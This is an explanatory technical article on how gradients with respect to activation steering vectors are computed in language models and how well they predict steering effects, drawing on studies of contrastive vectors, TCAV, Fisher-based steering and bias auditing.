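# Gradients with respect to activation steering vectors in language models

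## What a steering vector is and how a gradient is computed

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the internal state of a language model while it runs, to change what it writes. One vector might make the text more cheerful, and another might make the model answer in JSON. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. Because the vector enters the computation as an ordinary input, researchers can use calculus to work out how fast any number the model produces would change if each number in the vector changed slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient of that output with respect to the vector. Researchers use gradients to predict and explain what a given vector does and to look for better ones.

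### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that have the same design but different weights. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at every token position.

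Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block computes an update from the streams at the current and earlier positions, which is how information moves from one token to another. A feed-forward block then computes a second update from the vector at that position alone. Writing h for the residual stream at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, a layer does this:

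h_mid = h + attention(h and the streams at earlier positions)

h_next = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, treats this property as central to such work. A steering vector added halfway through the model stays in the sum and is part of every later layer's input, though a later layer may add something that cancels it.

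After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities. If the logit of "great" is 2 higher than that of "terrible", then "great" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other logits are. The model picks the next token using the logits at the last position, since attention runs only backwards and only that position has access to the whole input. It then appends the token to the text and starts again.

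### Adding the vector

Steering changes a single step of all this. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual from the altered value.

Most steering vectors come from subtraction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced the recipe under the name Activation Addition: run the model on two opposed prompts, such as "love" and "hate", record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second set from the first. A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaced it with a whole dataset of pairs. This method, CAA for short, averages the differences:

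v = (1/N) Σ_i [ h(positive prompt i) − h(negative prompt i) ]

Subtracting cancels whatever the two sides of a pair have in common, and quirks of individual pairs tend to average out. The result is called a contrastive vector, and computing it takes no gradient, whereas fitted vectors come from gradient descent on a stated objective. The two sides of a pair need not be opposites. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) paired each request with the same request plus an instruction, such as to answer in valid JSON, so that the difference isolates the instruction.

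In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They used template reviews like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and negative versions with words like "horrible" and "hated". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective, averaged it separately over the positive and negative reviews, and subtracted one average from the other. Four other methods gave mostly similar directions. Their cosine similarity to the subtraction vector ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, compared with 0.005 for a random direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

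Tigges and colleagues gave the model the start of a glowing review and steered it by adding larger and larger negative multiples of a sentiment direction at the first layer. The completions gradually became more negative, and were extremely negative by a multiple of −17. The researchers were wary of this test because large additions can push activations outside their normal range, but the smooth change gave them some confidence, as did separate experiments without additions.

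Papers differ in which token positions they add the vector to. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes adding it only at the final token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. CAA adds it at every position after the prompt, including every generated token. Stolfo and colleagues steer all positions, including the prompt. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, report separate results for steering throughout and for steering only during the prompt. Even steering only the prompt can affect the whole answer, because later positions attend to the altered ones.

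Values of α from different papers are hard to compare because the papers scale v differently. *Steering Awareness* leaves v at the length the subtraction produced. Stolfo and colleagues scale v to length 1, and for format instructions they then set the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation's component along v matches the average on inputs that contain the instruction. An α of 5 could therefore change the activation much more in one setup than in another, so derivatives per unit of α are also hard to compare.

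Activation steering often does worse than asking for the behaviour in the prompt, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) note in *Steer Like the LLM*. They measured how much a steering prompt shifts the activations at each token of the response and found strong shifts at some tokens and almost none at others. Most steering methods, including the plain h + αv scheme, instead apply the same α at every position they modify.

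### What a gradient measures

Computing a gradient requires a target quantity F, a single number that depends on the activations. For the movie reviews, a natural choice is the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible" at the last position. The gradient of F with respect to h is a list of slopes, one for each coordinate of h. Each slope is the change in F per unit change in that coordinate, for a very small change with all other coordinates fixed. In a model of Gaperon's width, the list has 4,096 entries.

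F has to be a single number because different outputs respond differently to the same change. Raising one coordinate may raise the logit of "great", lower that of "terrible", and affect each of the thousands of other logits differently. The matrix of all these slopes, with one row per output and one column per input, is called the Jacobian. To get a gradient, one picks a single output or combines several into one number, such as the difference between two logits, the log-probability of a given sentence, or a loss. The choice matters because the gradient of the "great" logit alone would favour changes that raise "great" and "terrible" together, which do little for sentiment.

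F must also vary smoothly. Researchers usually compute it from logits or from the probability of a text they have fixed in advance, because the model's final choice of token jumps abruptly from one token to another.

### Backward and forward differentiation

A small function shows how a computer obtains these slopes. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, use

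f(x₁, x₂) = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂)

at the point x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5, where f is about 11.65.

The backward method first evaluates the function and keeps every intermediate value. It then works back from the output to the inputs, multiplying the slopes along each route and adding the products where routes meet. The input x₁ affects the output through the logarithm, with slope 1/2, and through the product, with slope 5, for a total of 5.5. The input x₂ acts through the product, with slope 2, and through the sine, with slope −cos(5) ≈ −0.28, for a total of about 1.72. A single backward sweep computes both totals, and would also be enough for 4,096 inputs.

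The standard way of training neural networks uses this same procedure, called backpropagation, to compute gradients with respect to the model's weights. For steering, the weights are constants, and the sweep runs from F back to the residual stream at the chosen layer.

Baydin and colleagues say that computing a gradient backward takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. The alternative is to change each input slightly in turn and rerun the function, which would take more than 4,000 runs for one activation vector in Gaperon. In their benchmark on a function of 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as the function itself, and changing each input in turn took almost 29 times as long. The backward method is faster but uses more memory, because the intermediate values must stay available until the backward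 pass reaches them.

Forward-mode differentiation runs from the inputs to the output and starts with a direction in which the inputs change. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ both rise at a rate of 1. The logarithm then rises at 1/2, the product at 5 + 2 = 7 and the sine at about 0.28, so f rises at about 0.5 + 7 − 0.28 = 7.22. This is the directional derivative, the rate at which f changes along the chosen direction, and it equals the sum of the two slopes from the backward sweep (5.5 + 1.72). The computer calculates the rates alongside the ordinary values, so a single run yields both the function's value and its rate of change, as *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) stresses.

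In a language model, the researcher would feed in v as the direction at the steered layer, and a single forward run would give the rate of change of every logit along v. That run would not give the effect of any other direction. Recovering a full gradient this way would take one run per coordinate, just as recovering a full Jacobian by the backward method would take one sweep per output. The backward method is therefore better suited to problems with one target and no chosen direction, and the forward method to problems with one direction and many outputs of interest.

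### Sparse autoencoder features and activation patching

Individual coordinates of the residual stream seldom have a clear meaning, because models appear to use overlapping directions to store more concepts than they have coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to recover these directions. It turns an activation into a list of numbers, typically 16 to 128 times as long according to Zhang and colleagues, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and large numbers in the list, so most of the numbers end up at zero. Each learned direction is called a feature, often has a recognisable meaning, and can serve as a steering vector. The rebuilt activation is never exact, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors may accumulate through later layers.

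Activation patching tests whether an internal activation causes a difference in output. Tigges and colleagues ran a model on matched prompts such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", then copied activations from one run into the other, component by component, to see which copies changed the answer. They also tried swapping only the part of an activation that lies along a given direction. In Pythia-1.4b, at the best layer, swapping along the subtraction vector reversed the predicted sentiment in 82% of template reviews but in only 17% of phrases from real reviews. With a random direction, both rates were below 1%. With a direction fitted by gradient to the logit difference, they were 100% and 54%. The subtraction vector therefore captures something the model uses, but misses much of it in ordinary prose. Patching is slow because every swap needs its own run, and Zhang and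 colleagues describe gradients as a quick approximation for deciding which swaps are worth making.

### Four uses of the derivative

With these parts in place, a researcher can ask several things about a steered model:

- How sensitive is the output to a given vector? The directional derivative along v gives the answer for small strengths.
- Which direction would move the output most? Here the gradient itself supplies the candidate.
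- Through which layers, attention heads or features does the effect travel? This calls for gradients at intermediate points, with patching as the check.
- What does an activation incline the model to say, at the next token or further on? For that one needs the Jacobian from the activation to later outputs, usually as an average over many texts.

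## What the gradient with respect to a steering vector says

All four uses rest on one formula. Suppose a researcher adds αv to the residual stream at a chosen layer, at every position t in some set S, and computes a target quantity F from the result. Write g_t for the gradient of F with respect to the residual stream at position t, just after the addition. A small change dv in the vector moves the stream at each of these positions by α dv, and each move changes F by g_t · (α dv). The changes add up, so

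∇_v F = α Σ_{t in S} g_t

Summing the g_t doesn't count any effect twice, because the residual streams at different positions of the same layer are separate inputs to the layers above. For example, g_3 already includes any effect that position 3 has on position 7 through attention in later layers. A single backward pass computes all the g_t.

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has two coordinates and the model is steered at two positions with α = 1. If the position gradients are (0.6, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), the gradient for the shared vector is their sum, (0.8, 0.3). Raising the second coordinate lowers F through the first position and raises it through the second, but the sum shows only the net slope of 0.3.

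If α = 0, the gradient with respect to v is zero for every v, because changing v has no effect on the model. The sum of the g_t, written G below, is usually not zero at α = 0. G is the gradient with respect to the whole added vector αv, which makes it easier to compare between studies. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) derives the factor of α² in second derivatives with respect to v.

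### Why a bias inside the block trains differently

Layers already contain constant vectors of their own, called biases, and a method named BitFit adapts a model by training only those. A steering vector looks like one more bias. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, include a short lemma on why gradient descent treats the two differently. They place a bias b inside a block:

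y = W h_prev + b

h = h_prev + f(y)

Here W is a frozen matrix and f is whatever the block does to y before the result joins the residual stream. If g is the gradient that reaches h, a steering vector added to h receives αg. The bias receives J_fᵀ g, where J_f is the Jacobian of f, because the gradient has to pass back through f first. (The formula that Wu and colleagues print has an extra factor Wᵀ, which does not follow from their definitions, since b enters after W has acted. Their conclusion does not need it.)

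In the toy model, suppose f sets negative coordinates to zero, and the only negative coordinate is the second one at the second position. The bias gradient is then (0.6, −0.2) + (0.2, 0) = (0.8, −0.2). A gradient step that increases F would lower the second coordinate of the bias but raise the second coordinate of the steering vector. If f instead leaves y unchanged, the bias is added directly to the stream, and the two gradients differ only by the factor α.

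### What summing and averaging can cancel

If the second position's gradient had been (−0.6, 0.2), the sum would have been zero. F would still respond to steering at either position alone, but adding the same vector at both would have no first-order effect. Gradients can also cancel across prompts, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. A direction that raises F on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half has an average slope of zero, as does a direction that has no effect on F. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual gradients before combining them.

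Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, measured how closely individual tokens' contributions to the gradient align. They trained fixed vectors, each shared across all inputs and positions at its layer, to make a frozen model imitate a copy of itself trained with reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between two tokens' contributions averaged about 0.019 at lower and middle layers and about 0.14 near the output. For a thousand contributions of equal length, an average of 0.019 would make their sum about 14% as long as if they all pointed the same way, and an average of 0.14 would make it about 38% as long. Mutually perpendicular contributions would give about 3%. So most of what individual tokens contribute cancels, though less than if their contributions were perpendicular.

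Cai and colleagues found that fixed vectors shared across tokens worked well at lower and middle layers but worse near the output, even though gradients at different tokens agree most near the output. Gradients of comparable size reached both regions. Letting the strength vary from token to token along a single direction improved results at all four late layers they tested, and a control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not match this. Their explanation is that a constant addition near the output has few layers left to turn it into different effects in different contexts. Whether or not that is right, agreement between gradients is a poor guide to where a shared vector will work.

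They also give a condition for when one vector should be enough. Suppose each context has its own ideal correction, and the model is equally sensitive to errors in every context. For small corrections, the best shared vector is then the average of the ideal ones. The share of the total squared correction it captures is

SNR / (1 + SNR)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the squared size of the average divided by the mean squared deviation from it. A ratio of 3 gives 75%, and a ratio of 1/3 gives 25%. The result is a derivation under idealised assumptions, and the fraction concerns the fit to the corrections rather than the score on a task.

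### One backward pass, many directions

For any direction u added at the steered positions, the directional derivative of F is the dot product G · u. Once a backward pass has produced G, evaluating each direction takes only one dot product. A researcher could rank 100,000 sparse autoencoder features by their directional derivatives on a prompt without running the model again.

In the toy model, the direction (1, 0) has slope 0.8 and (0, 1) has slope 0.3. The steepest direction of length 1 is G divided by its length, (0.94, 0.35), with slope 0.85. This is only slightly steeper than (1, 0), so a direction can be close to optimal without being the gradient.

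The derivative with respect to the steering strength is the same kind of product:

dF/dα = v · G

The gradient can be related to the usual steering experiment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for instance, measures the logit of the desired answer token minus that of the undesired one, with and without steering. As the steering strength α shrinks to zero, the change in this difference, divided by α, approaches v · G, where v is the steering vector and G is the gradient at zero strength.

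A steering vector with a large slope on the examples of interest may also affect other examples. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) applies the same calculus to a generative model of particle collisions, adding vectors at each of 200 sampling steps to shift the mass of pairs of muons. To first order, the shift is the sum over the steps of the dot products between the vectors and the gradients, and for a fixed length it is largest when the two align. To move only the pairs in one region of the mass spectrum, the vectors must align with those pairs' gradients and as little as possible with the gradients of other pairs. The same holds for a language model if the aim is to change its answers to some prompts but not others.

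### Concept directions in image classifiers

Directional derivatives along concept directions go back to image classification. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a prediction such as "zebra". They collected images of striped things and random other images, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v_C. The sensitivity of class k to the concept on an image x is then

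S(x) = ∇h_k(x) · v_C

where h_k is the logit of the class and the gradient is with respect to the layer's activations. Their method, TCAV, reduces these slopes to one score per class:

TCAV score = (number of class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k images)

The score uses only the signs of the slopes, as Kim and colleagues point out, so it can be high even when the mean slope is negative. If 90 zebra images have a slope of 0.001 and 10 have a slope of −1, the score is 0.9 while the mean slope is about −0.1.

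Any set of images, even a random one, yields some vector. The researchers therefore typically trained the vector 500 times against different random images and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. With this test, they rejected a spurious "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

They also trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on images without captions gave an estimate of how much each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores followed this estimate closely. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the largest gradients, picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that slopes along a concept direction carry information about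 what a network uses. But the networks were small image classifiers, and the researchers never added the concept vector to the activations.

### At zero or at a vector already in use

Kim and colleagues computed derivatives at unmodified activations (v = 0), while Azizi and colleagues computed them with a contrastive vector already applied. The formula is the same in both cases, but the g_t differ because the later layers receive different activations.

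The toy model shows how much this can matter. Let the second derivative of F along (1, 0) be a constant −0.4. At strength s the change in F is then

0.8s − ½ · 0.4 · s² = 0.8s − 0.2s²

and the slope at that point is 0.8 − 0.4s.

| Strength | Linear prediction | Actual change in F | Slope at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
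| 4 | 3.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

At strength 3 the vector raises F by 0.6, a quarter of the linear prediction. The slope there is negative, so slightly less steering would raise F further. The vector helps but is too strong, though the negative slope alone could be misread as showing that it lowers F. The slope at zero, or at a vector in use, gives only the effect of a small change from that point. The total effect depends on every slope between the two.

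Part of the nonlinearity comes from the choice of target. Suppose that there are only two possible tokens and that steering raises the gap between their logits at a constant rate of 1 per unit of strength. The logit difference is then linear in steering strength, but the probability p of the favoured token rises at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when p is 0.95.

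Another part comes from the model's own layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the final residual stream into the activation at the steered layer, the added αv, and a term R(α) for everything the later blocks contribute in the steered run. The derivative of the stream with respect to α is therefore v plus the derivative of R. The paper also bounds the size of R, so αv dominates the sum at very large strengths. The model rescales the stream before computing logits, so making αv even longer barely changes them, and their slope with respect to α goes to zero whatever its initial value.

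### "Steepest" depends on the measure of length

The claim that the gradient is the steepest direction assumes that a vector's size is its Euclidean length. Suppose instead that movement along the second coordinate counts double, so that the constraint is v₁² + 4v₂² = 1. The steepest direction is now proportional to (0.8, 0.3/4) = (0.8, 0.075), and has a slope of 0.81 when scaled to meet the constraint. The previous steepest direction, (0.94, 0.35), must be scaled down to meet the constraint, which reduces its slope to 0.73, less than the 0.80 of (1, 0).

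If the squared length of a steering vector v is vᵀMv for some invertible matrix M, the steepest direction is proportional to M⁻¹G, where G is the gradient. The gradient is a list of slopes, so using it to decide which way to move v requires choosing M. *FishBack* (2026) describes ordinary additive steering as implicitly setting M to the identity matrix.

An alternative is to measure length by how much the model's predictions change. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, do this for vectors added just before the unembedding matrix W. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small added vector u it is approximately

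KL ≈ ½ uᵀFisher u, with Fisher = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where p is the list of next-token probabilities before steering. The expression uᵀFisher u equals the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its probability. A vector that raises every logit by the same amount costs nothing, in keeping with the fact that only differences between logits matter. A vector that raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves the others alone has a variance of p(1 − p) for that token's p. The cost is about 0.125 if the token had a probability of 0.5 and about 0.0005 if it had a probability of 0.001, roughly 250 times less. The Euclidean lengths of the two vectors might be the same.

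For an earlier layer, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) gives the corresponding matrix as JᵀHJ, where H is the Fisher matrix at the final layer and J is the Jacobian from the earlier layer to the final one. This matrix may have no inverse, because some directions may not affect the prediction. The paper therefore adds a multiple of a second, strictly positive matrix before inverting. Without this added term, the formula would allow very large steps along directions that appear not to affect the prediction, but the approximation behind the formula holds only for small steps.

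Researchers can use Euclidean length to limit how far the activation moves, or the KL measure to limit how much the next-token prediction changes. The steepest direction depends on this choice, so a report of that direction is incomplete without the measure used.

### Text that the model samples

Everything so far requires F to vary smoothly with v, but generated text changes in jumps because each token is a discrete choice. The derivative of the text with respect to v is therefore zero or undefined, which leaves no useful gradient to backpropagate.

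Most studies avoid the problem by fixing the text. For one of the training objectives they compare, Wu and colleagues take a response that already contains the desired concept and sum the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the preceding tokens. Every term is smooth in v. Azizi and colleagues use only the first generated token. For positive sentiment, for example, their loss is the negative log-probability of "Great".

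The score-function estimate, also known as REINFORCE, can also differentiate an average over sampled text. If the steered model writes response y with probability π(y), and y earns reward R(y), the gradient of the expected reward is the expected value of R(y) ∇ log π(y). To estimate it, the researcher samples responses, computes the gradient of each one's log-probability as if the text were fixed, multiplies each gradient by its response's reward, and averages the results. The reward need not be differentiable, so it can come from a program or a human judge.

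Gradient estimates from sampled answers are noisy. Suppose the model gives answer A or B with equal probability, only A earns a reward of 1, and steering raises A's logit by 1 per unit of strength. The true slope of the expected reward is 0.25, but a single sample gives an estimate of either 0.5 or 0. Entesari and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward, which does not bias the estimate.

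They also show that a gradient computed with earlier tokens held fixed omits part of the effect of steering. Steering at one position changes both the prediction there and the text the model writes afterward. For the KL divergence over a whole response, they split the gradient exactly into a term for each effect. Their method drops the second term, and they prove that the resulting error shrinks with the square of the steering size for responses of a fixed length. The guarantee does not extend to strong steering. When training on text sampled from the steered model, Cai and colleagues similarly keep each token's immediate contribution and leave out its influence on later tokens.

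Fixed text has the same limitation, because the steered model might never have written the earlier words on its own. The first-token target avoids this limitation because only the prompt comes before it, but one token can be a poor proxy for a behaviour. Azizi and colleagues use "I" for refusal, as in "I can't help with that", but "I'd be happy to help" also starts with "I".

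## How well the gradient predicts the effect of a full-strength vector

The directional derivative v · G predicts the effect of full-strength steering much better for some target quantities than for others. Differences between logits can change at a nearly constant rate over a useful range of strengths, but probabilities and losses don't, even in a model with no nonlinear layers.

### Why probabilities bend

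*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* works out the whole curve for a simplified language model. This model assigns each context a vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get logits, with nothing in between. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and the model has learned the next-token probabilities in its training data perfectly. Adding a contrastive vector at strength α then raises the logit of token z by αM(z), apart from a constant that all tokens share. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Differentiating the softmax gives

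dp(z)/dα = p(z) × (M(z) − M_avg)

where M_avg is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising, and it eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M of all. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then decline.

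Suppose that there are three tokens, A, B and C, with M equal to 2, 1 and 0.

| Strength | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Linear prediction for p(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

The slope at zero underestimates B's gain at first. By strength 4 it predicts about three times the true probability.

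The paper looks for this pattern in eleven real models, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. For each concept, it tracks the tokens that are most probable at a strength of 200. Most of their probabilities rise and then fall, and a few keep rising. The theory predicts an S-shaped curve for a concept as a whole. To test that, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another model to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but at some layers and strengths the output degenerated into mostly punctuation.

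Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, raises a different problem. In the simplified model its slope at α = 0 is zero for every steering vector, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum. The loss instead rises as

½ α² × (variance of M under the model's own predictions, averaged over contexts)

A first-order estimate of the general damage from steering is therefore zero for any vector. In the three-token example, the quadratic term predicts a rise of 0.059 at strength 1, and the actual rise is 0.088. On a million tokens of web text, the real models all had loss curves that were U-shaped around zero and flattened at large strengths. Predicting this kind of damage requires second derivatives, which the steering Hessian contains for every direction.

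### Log-odds and the range where they stay linear

In the three-token example, the log-odds of A against B rise by exactly 1 per unit of strength, however strong the steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that real models behave in much the same way. Their derivation makes three assumptions:

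- An activation is a sum of concept directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another.
- The probability that the model assigns to a concept is a logistic function of the activation's component along that concept's direction.
- The model gives the answer that fits the concept with that same probability.

Adding m times the direction d then raises the log-odds by m‖d‖², a constant rate. Examples of the behaviour in the prompt contribute a separate term, so that

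log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−β)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b is the starting point, and β makes each further example count for less.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model up to 128 examples of answers in a persona, such as a psychopathic one, then asked it to answer yes or no to whether it would say a statement that fits that persona. They fitted the four constants a, b, γ and β to the results and predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predictions and measurements had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take at each strength for the model to become more likely than not to answer in the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

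This is the best evidence here that a slope can hold at useful strengths. The result covers strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Bigelow and colleagues focused on ranges in which the response only rises, and they saw the pattern break down at larger strengths. They also fitted averages over many questions, which can follow a smooth line even when single questions do not. They estimated the slope a from steered runs and did not compare it with a gradient computed at zero strength, so the close fit shows that a straight line describes the log-odds, but not that one backward pass would give its slope. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

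If the log-odds are roughly linear in the vector's strength, it makes sense to predict them first and then convert to a probability. For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.01 and a vector raises its log-odds by 1 per unit of strength, the answer's probability at strength 6 is 0.80. Extrapolating from the slope of the probability at strength 0 would give 0.07.

### Random pushes and stable regions

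Switching to log-odds helps only if the logits change at a steady rate as the vector grows. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested first-order estimates on GPT-2. They added random vectors of various lengths to its activations and compared the change in loss with the size of the dot product between the gradient and the added vector. The two had a strong rank correlation for moderate perturbations, and they matched better at later layers and for smaller vectors. Length alone predicted the effect poorly, since the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with the vector's direction.

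A rank correlation shows that the gradient can sort perturbations by the size of their effect, but not that the sizes it predicts are right. Because the test used the absolute value of the dot product, it also couldn't show whether the gradient gets the sign right. Random vectors also differ from steering vectors. Olmo and colleagues found that, from layer 3 onward, the loss had clearly larger slopes along differences between two real activations than along random directions, and contrastive vectors are averages of such differences.

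Olmo and colleagues then used gradients to train sparse autoencoders. The standard version keeps the features with the largest values on each input. Theirs also favours features whose value times gradient is large, which is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the feature were switched off. They used the resulting features as steering vectors with lengths of 10 to 50. On average, the tokens associated with each feature gained more than five times as much probability as with the standard version. Gradients, which describe the effect of infinitesimal changes, were therefore still useful at steering strengths, at least for choosing directions in a small model from 2019.

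Janiak and colleagues, also in 2024, describe stable regions, parts of activation space where small pushes barely change the model's output. Inside such a region the gradient is close to zero in every direction, so a first-order estimate would miss the effect of a push large enough to cross the boundary. The S-shaped probability curves above also have flat ends, but the logits still change there, so they reveal the effect. In a stable region the logits are flat too, and only a larger push, or slopes taken further along the path, would reveal the change beyond the boundary.

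### Slopes measured over a range of strengths

One way around the problem is to measure the slope over realistic steering strengths. Researchers steer at several strengths, record the difference between the logits of the desired and undesired answers, and fit a straight line to that difference against strength. The slope of this line is called the vector's steerability. Fitting over a wide range of strengths averages out some of the curvature.

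Daniel Tan and colleagues (2024) studied how steerability varies across inputs and behaviours. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, they found that vectors often worked on average but had little effect on some inputs and moved others the wrong way. Some behaviours could not be steered at all, and vectors carried over poorly when the prompts changed. An average can hide this variation. If seven inputs have a slope of 1 and three have a slope of −0.5, the mean slope is 0.55, but steering makes three of the ten answers worse. In principle, the sign of v · G on each input could identify the inputs that steering would move the wrong way before any steering is done, at least for small strengths.

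*Understanding Unreliability* looks for the causes of unreliable steering in 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, which earlier work had tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It finds that steering is more reliable when the activation differences that make up the vector point in similar directions, and when the vector separates positive from negative examples well. Seven styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. The thesis concludes that one direction is often a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues tested a different kind of linearity, in how the effect changes with the vector's strength. Even if the effect were exactly linear in strength for every input, the vector would still be unreliable if the slope varied between inputs.

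Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use fitted slopes to check models for bias. Following Kim and colleagues, they define a model's sensitivity to a concept such as gender as the directional derivative along the concept's vector, but they estimate it by steering by finite amounts. They remove the mention of gender from the prompt, move the activation to a neutral point along the gender vector, steer it to eleven evenly spaced strengths from −1 to 1, and fit a line to the outputs. This range is meant to span the values the concept normally takes in the model.

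The effect of adding a vector at finite strength can be measured on any output, including sampled text, which can't be backpropagated through directly. Cyberey and colleagues sampled verdicts in a simulated court case and counted the convictions. Steering Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, towards "black" raised convictions with a slope of 19.7 percentage points per unit of strength. The usual test, which compares transcripts in African American and mainstream English, found a gap of only 2.9 points, but a slope and a difference between groups can't be compared directly. With a race vector built from another dataset, the slope fell to 4.6, though that vector came from a different layer and had a different scale. The two race vectors never gave effects of opposite sign in the four models tested on this task, but the sign of the text-based result often changed depending on whether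 the prompt implied race through dialect or stated it. In a further check, text-based bias scores moved towards the steering results when the inputs contained strong indirect cues to gender.

A derivative at zero and a slope fitted over a range can each miss effects. If the output changes as λ³, where λ is the strength, the derivative at zero is 0, but a line fitted over Cyberey and colleagues' eleven strengths has a slope of 0.71. If the output changes as λ², the derivative and the fitted slope are both 0, although steering fully in either direction changes the output by 1. An audit based only on the slope would classify this model as insensitive to gender. Cyberey and colleagues also say that starting from the neutral point leaves the slope unchanged, but that is true only if the output is linear along the vector. Otherwise, the slope is fitted to a different part of the curve from the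 one around the original activation.

### A predictor that skips the later layers

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens to predict which concepts can be steered, without computing a gradient or running a steered model. The logit lens applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. For prompts like "The opposite of hot is", Billa measures how often the top token is already the right one, here "cold". The predictor is this frequency at the layer where it is highest.

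Billa tested whether logit-lens accuracy predicts the effect of steering, using 24 families of prompts with the same structure, each with two possible answers. He steered the prompts for one answer towards the other with a contrastive vector and recorded the largest gain in the target answer's probability at any layer. Across the families, logit-lens accuracy and this gain had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the family about continents had an accuracy of 0.70 and gained 0.77 in probability, while families about odd and even numbers had accuracies below 0.05 and typically gained less than 0.01.

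The correlations depend on this controlled design. Across five families that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The predictor does better within a family, where its correlation with the steering effect across layers was 0.72 to 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B. This is partly because the predictor and the steering effect both rise towards the end of the model, and controlling for layer reduced the pooled correlation to 0.51. All the answers were also single tokens, which suit the logit lens best.

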